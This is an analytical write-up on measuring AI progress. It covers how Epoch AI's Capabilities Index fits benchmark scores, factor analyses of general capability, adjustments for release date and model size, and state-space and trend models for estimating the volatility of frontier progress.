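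| Candidate capability | Predicted WeirdML | Predicted ARC-AGI | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145.0 | 49.2% | 47.9% | 579 |
| 148.5 | 56.2% | 65.7% | 224 |
| 152.0 | 62.9% | 80.0% | 450 |
| 156.0 | 70.0% | 90.3% | 916 |

The best estimate is 148.5, which is much closer to the ARC-AGI figure because ARC-AGI is steeper. Raising the estimate by a few points would make the ARC-AGI prediction badly wrong but only slightly improve the WeirdML prediction.

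The *residual* is the actual score minus the predicted one. Here it is about +14 percentage points on WeirdML and −6 on ARC-AGI. These residuals estimate the AI model's model-specific variation. On WeirdML, the AI model scores like a typical model whose general level is 7.5 ECI points higher, and on ARC-AGI like one whose general level is 1.2 points lower.

Percentage points can mislead when we compare residuals on easy and hard benchmarks. On the logit scale, the WeirdML residual is 0.60. The same residual on a benchmark where the AI model is expected to score 95% would raise its score by only 2 points, to 97%. But when a score is near 100%, one lucky answer can produce a large residual on the logit scale, so neither scale is always best.

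Real residuals can be large. In Epoch AI's early data, three configurations had an ECI of 138.6, but their scores on OTIS Mock AIME ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 64% for o3-mini and 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Luck may explain part of this range, but Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's models are consistently better at software engineering and worse at maths relative to their general ECI. The maths gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within a point of their general ECI.

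Ho and colleagues had seen something similar in their residuals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variance using only one capability number per AI model.

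### Epoch's Bayesian version

In the Rosetta Stone paper, the error bar on an AI model's capability is how far that capability can move from its best estimate before the total error of the fit rises by 5%. The 5% is arbitrary, and we don't know how often the true value should fall within the error bars.

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI announced that the ECI had moved to a Bayesian method. Álvarez and Barry (2026) write in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI made the change because the new method's uncertainty estimates are better justified and it allows direct comparisons between AI models. Alexander Barry had been writing about the index as an independent statistician before Epoch AI hired him to manage it (*Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, 2026). Others were already building on his Bayesian version by August.

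A Bayesian fit starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for each unknown before seeing the data, and uses the scores to update it. The logistic formula stays the same. The main addition is an explicit description of how far actual scores scatter around the expected score μ:

standard deviation = 2s√(μ(1 − μ))

Each benchmark has its own noise level s, the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%. With s = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%.

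The scores follow a *beta distribution*, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 that can lean towards either end. Its two parameters here are μν and (1 − μ)ν, with ν = (1 − 4s²) / (4s²). For s = 0.1, ν is 24. Because a beta distribution cannot produce scores of exactly 0 or 1, Epoch AI first changes them to 0.001 or 0.999. This step matters because the beta curve treats 99.9% and 99.99% as quite different results. Tim H (2026) objects to it in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

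The noise level includes much more than luck. At s = 0.1, the scatter is 10 percentage points, which is what luck alone would produce on a test of 25 independent questions. On 300 questions, luck would produce only about 3 points, so most of the scatter would have to come from specialisation, differences in how testers ran the benchmark, or a poorly fitting logistic curve. The ECI lumps all of these together, just as the uniqueness does in a linear factor model.

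Noise levels also determine how much each benchmark counts. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have s = 0.1, a 10-point error near the middle of the curve shifts the implied capability by 5 ECI points on WeirdML but only 1.9 on ARC-AGI. If we treat both curves as known, the two invented scores determine the new AI model's capability to within about 3 ECI points either way, with 90% probability.

The priors for capability and difficulty are flat and very wide, so they have little influence. For slopes and noise levels, Epoch AI uses a *hierarchical* prior, which estimates from the data how much these values vary across benchmarks. A benchmark with only a few scores therefore gets a slope close to the typical one, unless its scores are strong evidence for a different slope. The model does not use release dates, companies or computing power. If it assumed steady progress over time, it would smooth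 away some of the jumps that a measure of volatility should capture.

The fit produces thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, each reasonably consistent with the scores. During the fit, the difficulties must add up to zero and the slopes must multiply to 1, which keeps the scale from shifting or stretching. Epoch AI then rescales each set to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at their fixed values. An AI model's published ECI is its average capability across the rescaled sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

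The two anchor models therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other AI model describes its position relative to them. Suppose that, in one of the sets, the gap between the anchors is 5% wider than average before rescaling. An AI model that would otherwise score 170 then scores about 169, and other models near that level shift by about the same amount. Today's frontier models therefore share part of their uncertainty, and this shared part largely cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's.

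In September 2026, before the change, Epoch AI gave 90% intervals of 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The intervals overlap, and we can't tell from them alone how confident to be that Gemini 2.5 Pro is better. With the Bayesian method, we can compare the two models directly by counting the share of sets in which Gemini 2.5 Pro has the higher capability. The same sets could provide the uncertainty of each step in the frontier, which a volatility model needs.

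An AI model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. If it qualifies, its other scores count too, even those near 0% or 100%. For example, the original GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, so neither score would count toward the four. Benchmark scores must run from 0 to 1, which excludes Elo ratings. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index currently includes 41 benchmarks.

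### A check against time horizons

Ho and colleagues tested their scale on METR's time horizons, which were not among its benchmarks. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using a random 60% of the AI models for which METR had published one. The line's predictions for the other 40% accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithms of their horizons (R² = 0.85).

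Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, reached an R² of 0.75, and the median was 0.62 among the 18 benchmarks that shared enough AI models with METR's data. Some had a negative R², meaning they predicted worse than guessing the average every time. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten AI models, and high values are easy to get from so few.

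The fitted line is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with C on the paper's scale. Each gain of 0.19 units doubles the horizon. That is about 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points per doubling that Epoch AI reported when it launched the index.

An R² of 0.85 is good evidence that the scale measures something beyond the particular benchmarks in it. But a high R² was likely from the start, because the AI models span several years of progress. The split was also random, so the AI models being predicted usually came out between others used to fit the line. Forecasting the next release is harder. The test also provides little evidence about whether the scale correctly measures the steps between successive frontier models, which would require comparing AI models released close together.

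### Averages, gaps and duplicate benchmarks

In educational testing, the logistic formula gives the probability that a student answers one question correctly. The Rosetta Stone paper and the ECI apply it to the average score on a whole benchmark, but an average of many logistic curves is not necessarily logistic.

If half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of 130 and half have a difficulty of 160, all with a slope of 0.21, AI models with capabilities of 130, 140, 150 and 160 should score 25%, 45%, 55% and 75%. Capability rises by 10 points each time, but the score rises by 20 percentage points, then 10, then 20. A single logistic curve cannot reproduce the slower rise in the middle, so a fit that relied heavily on this benchmark would show progress slowing down and then picking up again. Such errors will partly cancel across dozens of benchmarks, but they can make steady progress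 look erratic. Using scores on individual questions would avoid the problem, but they are much harder to collect.

Ho and colleagues suspect a related error with new benchmarks. Few AI models do well on them at first, so most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, which may lead the fit to overestimate the benchmarks' difficulty.

The choice of tests also affects each AI model's score. The invented AI model above had an estimated capability of 148.5 based on two benchmarks. The estimate would have been 156.0 with only the WeirdML result and 147.3 with only the ARC-AGI result. Developers may prefer to publish results that make their AI models look good. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards, but an AI model with few scores can still seem to jump ahead because it happened to take tests that suit it.

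Splitting a benchmark in two can also change the estimates. Suppose WeirdML's creators publish it as two halves, each with the same difficulty and slope as the original, and the AI model scores 70% on both. Least squares then counts the WeirdML error twice, and the estimated capability rises from 148.5 to about 149.5, even though the split adds no new information about the AI model.

The Bayesian method only partly solves this. If the scatter on WeirdML were pure luck, each half would be noisier than the whole, so the fit would estimate more noise and give each half about half the weight. But if the AI model scores well because it is unusually good at machine-learning problems, it will do unusually well on both halves. The fit treats the two results as independent evidence, so WeirdML gets about twice its former weight and the credible interval is too narrow. Several closely related coding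 benchmarks would have a similar effect, pulling every AI model's measured capability towards its coding ability.

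## What the general factor measures and what is left over

The general factor only summarises correlations between benchmark scores. These correlations can arise in several ways, so the factor is not necessarily an ability that AI models have. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* nevertheless takes its single factor as strong evidence for a general capability and infers that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

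Krakauer distinguishes two concepts from the debate about human intelligence. *Psychometric g* is the pattern of positive correlations that Spearman observed, and *psychological g* is a single capacity that causes this pattern. The evidence for psychometric g is very strong, but there are several theories in which it exists and psychological g does not.

Godfrey Thomson proposed one of these theories in 1916, and it is easy to apply to AI. Suppose that AI models differ in 100 small skills that vary independently, and that each benchmark draws on a random 70 of them. Two benchmarks will share 49 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.70. A one-factor model with a loading of 0.84 on every benchmark would fit these correlations well, even though no general ability exists.

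With AI models, the spread of release dates also adds to the correlations. We can at least measure how much of the general factor comes from this spread.

### Adjusting for release date

For date adjustment, the analyst first fits a straight line to each benchmark's standardised scores, with release date as the predictor. The analyst then replaces each score with its residual from that line, standardises the residuals, and fits the factor model again.

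If two benchmarks correlate with each other at r, and with release date at b₁ and b₂, the correlation between their residuals is

(r − b₁b₂) / √((1 − b₁²)(1 − b₂²))

In the earlier example of eight invented AI models, four old and four new, maths and coding scores correlated at 0.94 overall but not at all within each generation. If each generation came out on a single day, both scores correlate with release date at 0.97. The product of those two correlations is 0.94, which equals the overall correlation between maths and coding, so no correlation is left after adjusting for date.

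However, adjusting for release date can shrink the general factor even when there is only one ability. In the earlier example with three benchmarks, the general factor had loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and accounted for 65% of the total variance. Suppose the factor has a correlation of 0.7 with release date, and release date affects scores only through the factor. Adjusting for release date then lowers the three correlations between benchmarks from 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 to 0.57, 0.47 and 0.40, and the general factor's share of the variance falls to about 50%. The share falls because AI models of the same age differ less in general capability, while the specific parts of their scores vary as much as before.

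Zhu adjusted for release date in his data on 96 configurations and twelve benchmarks. The scores date from 6 July 2026, and one organisation ran every test with the same set-up. A logistic curve in release date accounted for about half the variance in the first factor (R² = 0.505). The adjustment lowered that factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%.

We should expect a fall of about this size if the general factor lost the half that tracks the calendar and nothing else changed. The squared loadings summed to 7.79 for the first factor and 2.66 for the other two combined. Halving the first sum and leaving the second alone gives the first factor a share of 59% (ignoring the restandardisation). The fall therefore gives little reason to think that the rest of the general factor breaks up into separate abilities.

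The size of the fall is also very uncertain. Zhu resampled his configurations 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. He had decided in advance to count a fall of at least 15 points as a success, so he reports the 14.9-point fall as a failure, but a miss of 0.1 points is meaningless with an interval this wide. When he kept only one configuration of each AI model, which left 89 configurations, the fall was 24.1 points.

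On the 58 configurations with known training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share of the variance by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that this is because later models are also larger, so the two predictors split the variance they share. But how the regression splits that variance does not affect the residuals. A likelier explanation is that compute also accounts for part of the smaller factors, which raises the first factor's share of what remains.

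Zhu stresses that the date-related part contains real progress, so adjusting for date does not remove an error from the data. The adjustment changes the question from whether AI models improve at everything over time to whether the better of two models from the same month is better at everything.

The second question is more relevant to a volatility model, because an innovation is also a departure from a trend. But most departures on a leaderboard are not innovations at the frontier. For example, a small, cheap model may score far below a flagship model released in the same week without indicating a setback for AI.

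### Adjusting for size

Much of the difference between AI models of the same age comes from their size. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but developers of open models do. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that range from parsing logical formulas to detecting sarcasm.

For each part, he fitted a logistic curve that predicts the score from the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The R² ranged from 0.12 to 0.52. He then correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34.

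Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such data appears to be a proxy for model size. I think the evidence supports a weaker claim. In his linear model, size accounts for about half the variance in the first factor (R² = 0.474), and the average correlation after adjusting for size is still substantial, at 0.48. If larger models are more capable because they are larger, adjusting for size also removes some of the variation in capability.

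Kearns also reports that the largest factor accounted for 72% of common variance in a plain linear model but only 41% in a model that includes size and applies a logit transformation. The transformation alone lowered the share to 41%, so size did not contribute to the drop. (Zhu admits that he based his 15-point threshold on a misreading of these figures.) Kearns's factors can correlate with each other, so a smaller first factor doesn't mean the benchmarks have less in common.

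*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, using their answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. It fitted a bifactor model, which has a general factor and a narrower factor for each benchmark. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, with a slope of 1.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Five of the six narrower factors had slopes between −0.08 and 0.13, while the factor for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, had a slope of 0.52. So larger open models mainly have higher general capability, along with some extra knowledge.

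### What is left over

If scores contained only general capability and unrelated specific parts, a single index would predict an unseen benchmark about as well as several factors. Zhu tested this on four "economic" benchmarks, which cover professional work and multi-step tool use. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. He fitted each prediction on four-fifths of the configurations and measured its error on the rest.

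In ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, the average alone accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Three factors raised this to 81% and cut the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. The three factors also helped predict seven of the eight other benchmarks.

Three factors did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks with methods based on decision trees, which sort AI models into groups by thresholds. But tree methods fitted these data poorly, probably because 96 configurations are too few for them, so the linear result deserves more weight.

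It still doesn't show that economic work is a separate ability. After date adjustment, parallel analysis kept only one factor. The economic benchmarks formed a group only when Zhu extracted three factors anyway, and those factors correlated strongly with each other. The predictors also included benchmarks closely related to the hidden ones, such as Terminal-Bench Hard, which helped predict Terminal-Bench v2.1. Zhu says that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test.

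Some of the remaining variation separates models by company. Epoch AI calls the second component in its principal component analysis "Claudiness". It has positive weights on tests of operating a computer over many steps and negative weights on visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five AI models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

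The component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Filling in missing scores from similar AI models may also have strengthened it, since the models most similar to a Claude model may often be other Claude models. I still think the pattern is real, because the ECI residuals described earlier also show Claude models doing better at software engineering and worse at maths, and that analysis did not rely on filled-in scores.

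Open models show a similar influence. Hardy and colleagues divided the variance in leaderboard scores among several sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for the largest share, 43%. The contributor accounted for about 9%, compared with 4% for the model's architecture and 2% for how its developers had tuned it for use. The contributor category covers who submitted the model, how well they documented it and whether it is still available, and it also picks up unrecorded differences in training.

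The same study found that training choices can improve some abilities while weakening others. Models tuned to follow instructions in a chat format scored much higher on the narrower factor for instruction following (+1.82), lower on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories (−1.03), and slightly lower on the general factor (−0.22). The tuning was not randomly assigned, so the models may also have differed in other ways.

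These leftovers affect the top of the ranking most. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models again by the general factor, after controlling for size, tuning and contributor. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%. A frontier series contains only record holders, so it is especially sensitive to this reshuffling. When a model sets a record partly through its specific strengths, the record looks like a jump in general capability.

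Krakauer suggests that the benchmark-specific parts of scores have grown. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight AI models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. He links the fall to the arrival of reasoning models but warns that the samples are too small to confirm this. Random scores for four AI models on four benchmarks would typically give a first component that accounts for around 60% of the variance, so the 64% figure is almost no evidence about the structure of newer models' scores.

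### Giving each model several abilities

An obvious next step is to extend the logistic model so that each AI model has several abilities. With two abilities, the formula becomes

expected score = σ(α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ − D)

A benchmark now has a slope for each ability, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many AI models have shown the opposite pattern. No single capability scale can put people and AI models in the right order on both tests, so a second ability would help in such cases.

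Present data contain too few scores to estimate several abilities per model. The one-ability fit in the Rosetta Stone paper had about five scores for each number it estimated. Fitting four abilities per model to the same data would require estimating 906 numbers (716 abilities and 190 difficulties and slopes), with about 1.5 scores for each.

Many different sets of abilities would then fit the scores about equally well, and repeated runs of the same program could produce different ones. An analyst can reduce the ambiguity with stronger priors, for example by assuming that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. But like the assumption of steady progress that the ECI avoids, such a prior would smooth out some of the jumps.

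### One ability or many

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why a single dimension accounts for so much of the variance. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, AI models have many separate abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. They do all of it because customers want models that are good at many things.

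Both have precedents. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary web text and soon beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, even after adjusting for date. In a contingent world, a company with a large budget can improve every ability more than a smaller rival that releases a model on the same day, so the correlations would remain. Adjusting for model size would remove some of the effect of budgets, but companies also spend money on data and on training after the main run, which parameter counts don't reflect.

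Epoch AI proposes testing AI models on unusual tasks they weren't trained for and checking whether the scores follow general capability. If they do, that favours the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Selection is also a problem, because benchmarks attract attention when the top models do badly on them.

A controlled training experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could take two copies of the same AI model, train one further on maths alone, and compare the copies on coding, vision and office work. In a purely deep world, the extra training would either improve everything or fail to improve maths, while in a purely contingent world it would improve only maths. The result would probably fall in between, and measuring how much the other skills improved would be more useful than declaring either view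 correct.

Epoch AI sees its second component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. It gives more weight to the heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, since developers would have less need for these if any good training improved everything. It acknowledges, though, that training in such environments might also improve performance on other tasks. The tuning results from Hardy and colleagues also support the contingent explanation, though mostly for small open models. I think the evidence rules out a purely deep explanation but leaves open how much of the general factor comes from joint investment.

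### Shared shocks and coinciding shocks

The two explanations have different implications for volatility. In a deep world, every innovation in general capability is a change in one underlying ability. If the general factor becomes more volatile, that ability has become more volatile.

In a contingent world, the general factor is an average of many abilities, and its volatility also depends on how often their innovations coincide. For k abilities with the same volatility s, whose innovations all correlate with each other at ρ, the volatility of the average is

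s√(1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ)

Take four abilities, each with a volatility of 6 ECI points per square root of a year (an invented figure).

| Correlation between innovations | Volatility of each ability | Volatility of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.0 |

If the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5, the general factor's volatility rises by more than 50%, even though no single ability has become more volatile. This could happen if companies used to improve maths in one release and coding in the next, then began saving improvements for a few large releases.

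A stochastic volatility model fitted only to the general factor would detect the increase in volatility but not its cause. To find the cause, we would need a separate series for each ability, so that we could check whether the individual series had become more volatile or had only begun to move together. The distinction matters to someone concerned with one ability, such as a security team worried about hacking, because in this example the uncertainty about that ability has not changed.

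Separate abilities can still be affected by the same shocks. Epoch AI expects that in a contingent world, capabilities would keep improving broadly only while growth and investment let developers pay for each improvement. A sudden loss of funding could therefore slow progress on every benchmark at once, which would appear in a one-factor model as a single large negative shock to general capability.

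## Turning model scores into a series of progress over time

The factor models described so far produce one capability estimate per AI model and don't use dates. To measure volatility, or to study an event at a particular date such as a loss of funding, the analyst first has to turn these estimates into a series over time. The usual tool is a *state-space model*, which treats capability as a hidden quantity that changes over time and each estimate as a noisy measurement of it.

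### Drift, innovation and measurement error

The simplest version has two equations:

new capability = old capability + gt + w

estimate = new capability + e

Here t is the time in years since the last reading, and g is the drift, or trend, in points per year. The innovation w has mean zero and variance σ²t, where σ is the volatility, so innovations tend to be larger after longer gaps. The measurement error e has variance r, which does not depend on the gap.

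*Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (Wang, Berger and Burdick, 2013) applies a model of this kind to reading tests taken at irregular intervals by 1,983 pupils in a Mississippi school district. The drift, or expected growth, slows as a pupil's ability rises. It is capped at 14 days of growth between two tests, because pupils may not improve on holiday. The innovation allows a pupil's ability to fall, for instance over the summer.

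Repeated tests of a pupil measure the same person, but an AI model normally doesn't change after its release, and the next estimate comes from a different system. The hidden quantity therefore has to be something that persists between releases, such as the best capability developers can deliver at a given date.

The *Kalman filter*, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates the hidden quantity one reading at a time. If the innovations and errors follow bell curves, the filter performs what *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) calls the optimal Bayesian update.

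Suppose the frontier stood at an estimated 150 half a year ago, with a typical error of 1 point. With a drift of 14 points a year, the forecast for today is 157. If the volatility is 3, the variance of this forecast is 1 from the old estimate plus 9 × 0.5 from half a year of innovations, or 5.5. A new AI model now comes out with an estimate of 161 and a typical error of 2, which is a variance of 4. The filter moves from the forecast towards the new estimate by the fraction

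5.5 / (5.5 + 4) = 0.58

This puts the frontier at 157 + 0.58 × 4, or about 159.3, with a typical error of 1.5. If testers had run the new AI model on only a few benchmarks and its score had a typical error of 5, the fraction would be 0.18 and the frontier would be at 157.7. The filter would then attribute most of the surprise to measurement error.

The filter needs a value for σ, which the analyst can estimate from how far each new reading misses its forecast. Each value of σ implies a typical size for these misses. With σ = 3, the typical miss in the example is √9.5, or 3.1 points, so a miss of 4 is unremarkable. The analyst tries many values of σ and keeps the one that makes the whole series of misses most probable.

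Measurement error also produces misses, but its effect tends to reverse at the next reading, while a true innovation stays in the series. If an AI model's estimate is 3 points too high by luck, the next change will tend to look 3 points too small. With readings every three months, an annual volatility of 3 points and a typical error of 2 points, the change between two readings has a variance of 2.25 from innovation and 8 from the two measurement errors. Measurement error therefore accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variance, and successive changes have a correlation of −0.39.

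Uneven gaps between observations help to separate innovations from day-to-day fluctuations, because only the innovations grow with the gap. Wang and colleagues warn of a substantial risk of confusing the two when a pupil's tests are evenly spaced. They therefore gave all pupils the same innovation variance, while letting the day-to-day fluctuations differ between pupils.

For AI models, we can also use the published uncertainty of each estimate. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, the interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7 and the one for Gemini 3 Pro from 151.5 to 158.4. An analyst who assumed the same measurement error throughout could mistake this improvement in measurement for a fall in volatility. The intervals overstate the noise in the difference between neighbouring models' scores, because the error those scores share largely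 cancels.

### Which AI models belong in the series

Using every release gives the most data, but it adds variation that isn't progress over time. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, with ECI scores of 150.0, 144.2 and 139.8. Because no time passed between these releases, the state-space model allows no innovation between them and has to treat the 10-point spread as measurement error, although it reflects differences in size and price.

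Most analyses therefore keep only the AI models that set a new record. Epoch AI started with 149 models and kept 17. Its scores for five releases in late 2025 show how much this removes.

| AI model | Release in 2025 | ECI | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November | 150.3 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 154.0 | 154.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 149.9 | 154.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December | 152.0 | 154.0 |
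| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December | 152.9 | 154.0 |

Only Gemini 3 Pro enters the series. GPT-5.1 is excluded because it scored 0.08 points below the record GPT-5 Pro set in October. The intervals around both scores are more than 3 points wide, so whether GPT-5.1 counted was a matter of chance.

A record is a running maximum, so it never falls. Suppose four successive flagships score 150, 147, 149 and 153. The changes are −3, +2 and +4, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The record is 150, 150, 150 and 153, so its changes are 0, 0 and +3. Their standard deviation is 1.4, so using the record roughly halves the apparent volatility. The estimates do include such declines. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in its first version, 142.5 in the May update and 146.2 in the June update, though the intervals are wide enough that the dip may be noise.

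Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. A disappointing release does not remove the older, better AI model from the market, so the best available capability does not fall. But someone who wants to know how reliably developers turn investment into capability needs a series that includes the disappointing releases.

A running maximum also favors estimates that are too high by chance. If four AI models all have a true capability of 150 and a typical error of 2, the highest estimate will average about 152. With ten such models, it will average about 153. Growing competition can therefore raise the record slightly without any progress, and the inflated record then makes the next true advance look smaller.

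Using only named flagship models avoids much of this selection. Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as one alternative to record-setters. This series can fall, but it mixes companies. It rises by almost 4 points from GPT-5.1 to Gemini 3 Pro and then falls by 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, all within eleven days, although no company's capability fell. Giving each company its own series, with a shared trend, would avoid these swings but leave very few points in each series.

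The same study also used two daily series. One carries each record forward unchanged until the next, and the other draws a straight line between them. Neither contains more information than the records themselves. Epoch AI used the interpolated series because more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress. Daily values are reasonable for fitting a trend, since they stop busy months from dominating it, but they are useless for measuring volatility. If progress is perfectly regular and the record rises by exactly 7 points every half-year, the carried-forward series changes by zero on almost every day and jumps by 7 twice a year, so its volatility is about 10. The interpolated series rises by the same amount every day, so its volatility is zero.

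Release schedules affect apparent volatility even without daily values. With a volatility of 3, the typical innovation is 2.1 points over half a year but only 0.9 over a month, so a company that switches to monthly releases will seem to progress in smaller, steadier steps. Dividing by the square root of the elapsed time corrects for this, but it also magnifies measurement error, which doesn't shrink when releases are closer together. If each estimate has a typical error of 1 point, the volatility calculated without correcting for that error is 3.6 with half-yearly releases and 5.7 with monthly ones, though the true value is still 3. A study that ignored measurement error could report a large rise in volatility when developers had only started releasing models more often.

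### Why the trend comes first

A wrong trend produces false innovations. For example, progress might be perfectly smooth at 8 points a year for two years and 16 points a year for the next two, with a release every six months. That gives four steps of 4 points followed by four of 8. With a single constant drift, the best estimate is 6 points a step, which leaves four innovations of −2 followed by four of +2. The estimated annualized volatility is then 2.8, though the true value is zero.

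If the analyst instead estimates the drift from the first two years and keeps it fixed, the innovations are zero at first and +4 afterwards, which would look like a sudden rise in volatility. The run of positive signs suggests that the innovations are not independent, but four independent innovations would all have the same sign by chance one time in eight.

*Variational Temporal IRT* (2023) models learners' ability as a random walk without drift. This may do little harm when ability changes slowly between exercises, but for AI it would treat all steady progress as random shocks.

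A trend that is too flexible causes the opposite error, because a curve with enough bends can pass through all 17 records and leave no innovations. A common compromise is to let the drift g follow its own random walk, changing a little at each step. Each surprise can then combine a lasting change in speed, a one-off jump and measurement error, which are hard to separate with so few points.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) shows how much the scatter around a trend depends on the curve chosen. The paper fits an S-shaped curve, instead of METR's exponential one, to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting AI models. The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for the exponential, so the typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes. The same time horizons therefore look more than three times as scattered around the exponential as around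 the S-curve.

This comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. The S-curve's forecast has also been poor. Its growth starts to slow in June 2025, when the best horizons were about 100 minutes. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at that point, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, but METR has since put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast. Their result also shows that a close fit is weak evidence that a curve is right.

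### Evidence that the slope changed

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most thorough attempt to find the right trend. It tested eight candidate curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. The curves were a straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five smoothly accelerating curves, ranging from one that accelerates very gently to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

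For each curve, Epoch AI fitted the data up to a cut-off date, predicted all later data, then added one more observation and repeated. Before comparing the curves, it chose prediction errors within six months of the cut-off as its main criterion. Predicting later data is a much better test than fit alone, since fitting past noise doesn't improve a flexible curve's predictions.

On the three measures that accelerated, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. The broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. But several accelerating curves predicted any single measure about as well, so the study cannot determine the exact rate of growth.

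A single straight line fitted the WeirdML scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because AI models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The three accelerating measures lean towards maths and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results, so the speed-up may be smaller in other areas.

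Estimated volatility in 2024 depends on how we classify the one-off jump. Treating it as part of the trend removes it from the innovations and makes volatility look low, but if it is an innovation, it may be one of the largest in the series. We can't tell from the scores which is right, because reasoning models arrived only once. A forecaster in 2023 could not have known the date or size of the jump, which is a good reason to count it as a surprise when measuring how predictable progress has been.

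*AI capabilities progress has sped up* instead fitted two lines that had to meet, and found slopes of 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 after. Epoch AI resampled the data and got 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date where the lines meet. All of those dates are before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024.

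Reasoning models could still be the cause, because two lines that must meet cannot represent a sudden jump. If the true pattern were a jump of about 3 points in September followed by the steeper slope, the later line, extended backwards, would cross the earlier one around April. The two analyses may therefore describe the same event.

Ho and colleagues ran a similar test in the Rosetta Stone paper. They fitted a line with one bend to the frontier, estimated the bend's date from the data, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year at the bend in April 2024, a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold. They used much the same benchmark data as the ECI, so their result does not independently confirm Epoch AI's.

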